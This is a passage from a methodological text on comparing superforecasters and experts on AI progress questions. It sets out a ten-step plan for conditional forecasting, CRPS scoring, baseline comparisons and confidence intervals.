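More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. Analysts could still register a regression of those answers on the 2030 spending forecasts before anyone knows either result. A new comparison should ask conditional questions from the start, and its plan might read:

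1. Define each group by name before forecasting begins, and use the same people for the driver and the outcome. Report how many answered both.
2. Tell everyone the best current estimate of each driver, and ask for its future value, a response curve and an unconditional forecast. Collect answers before any discussion and again afterwards.
3. Prefer a driver that will resolve on several dates at very different values. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* has resolved for two dates so far, at 31,700 and 321,000.
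4. Score the driver forecasts by CRPS on a logarithmic scale, and the response forecasts by CRPS at the realized driver value, interpolating as announced beforehand. Name these two differences between the groups as the main results.
5. Compare individuals' average scores, or medians of equally large random samples from each group. Taking the median improved accuracy in the tournament by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between groups, so a median of 32 people has an unfair advantage over a median of six.
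6. Include at least eight benchmarks, some of which informed people expect to stall. Report the average signed error and the variance separately for each group. Then correct each forecast by the group's average signed error on the other benchmarks, and see whether the ranking survives.
7. Score the no-change rule and the trend rule on the same questions. If neither group beats them, say so before ranking the groups.
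8. Calculate confidence intervals that allow for teams and for questions sharing a resolution date, and set the number of questions with the sample-size formula given earlier.
9. Assign the result to a cell of the two-by-two table only if both intervals exclude zero. Otherwise report the undecided row or column as a tie.
10. If too few people complete the response curves, run the regression across forecasters, but only where realized spending falls inside the range that both groups forecast. Label it exploratory, and publish the slope with and without the control for optimism.
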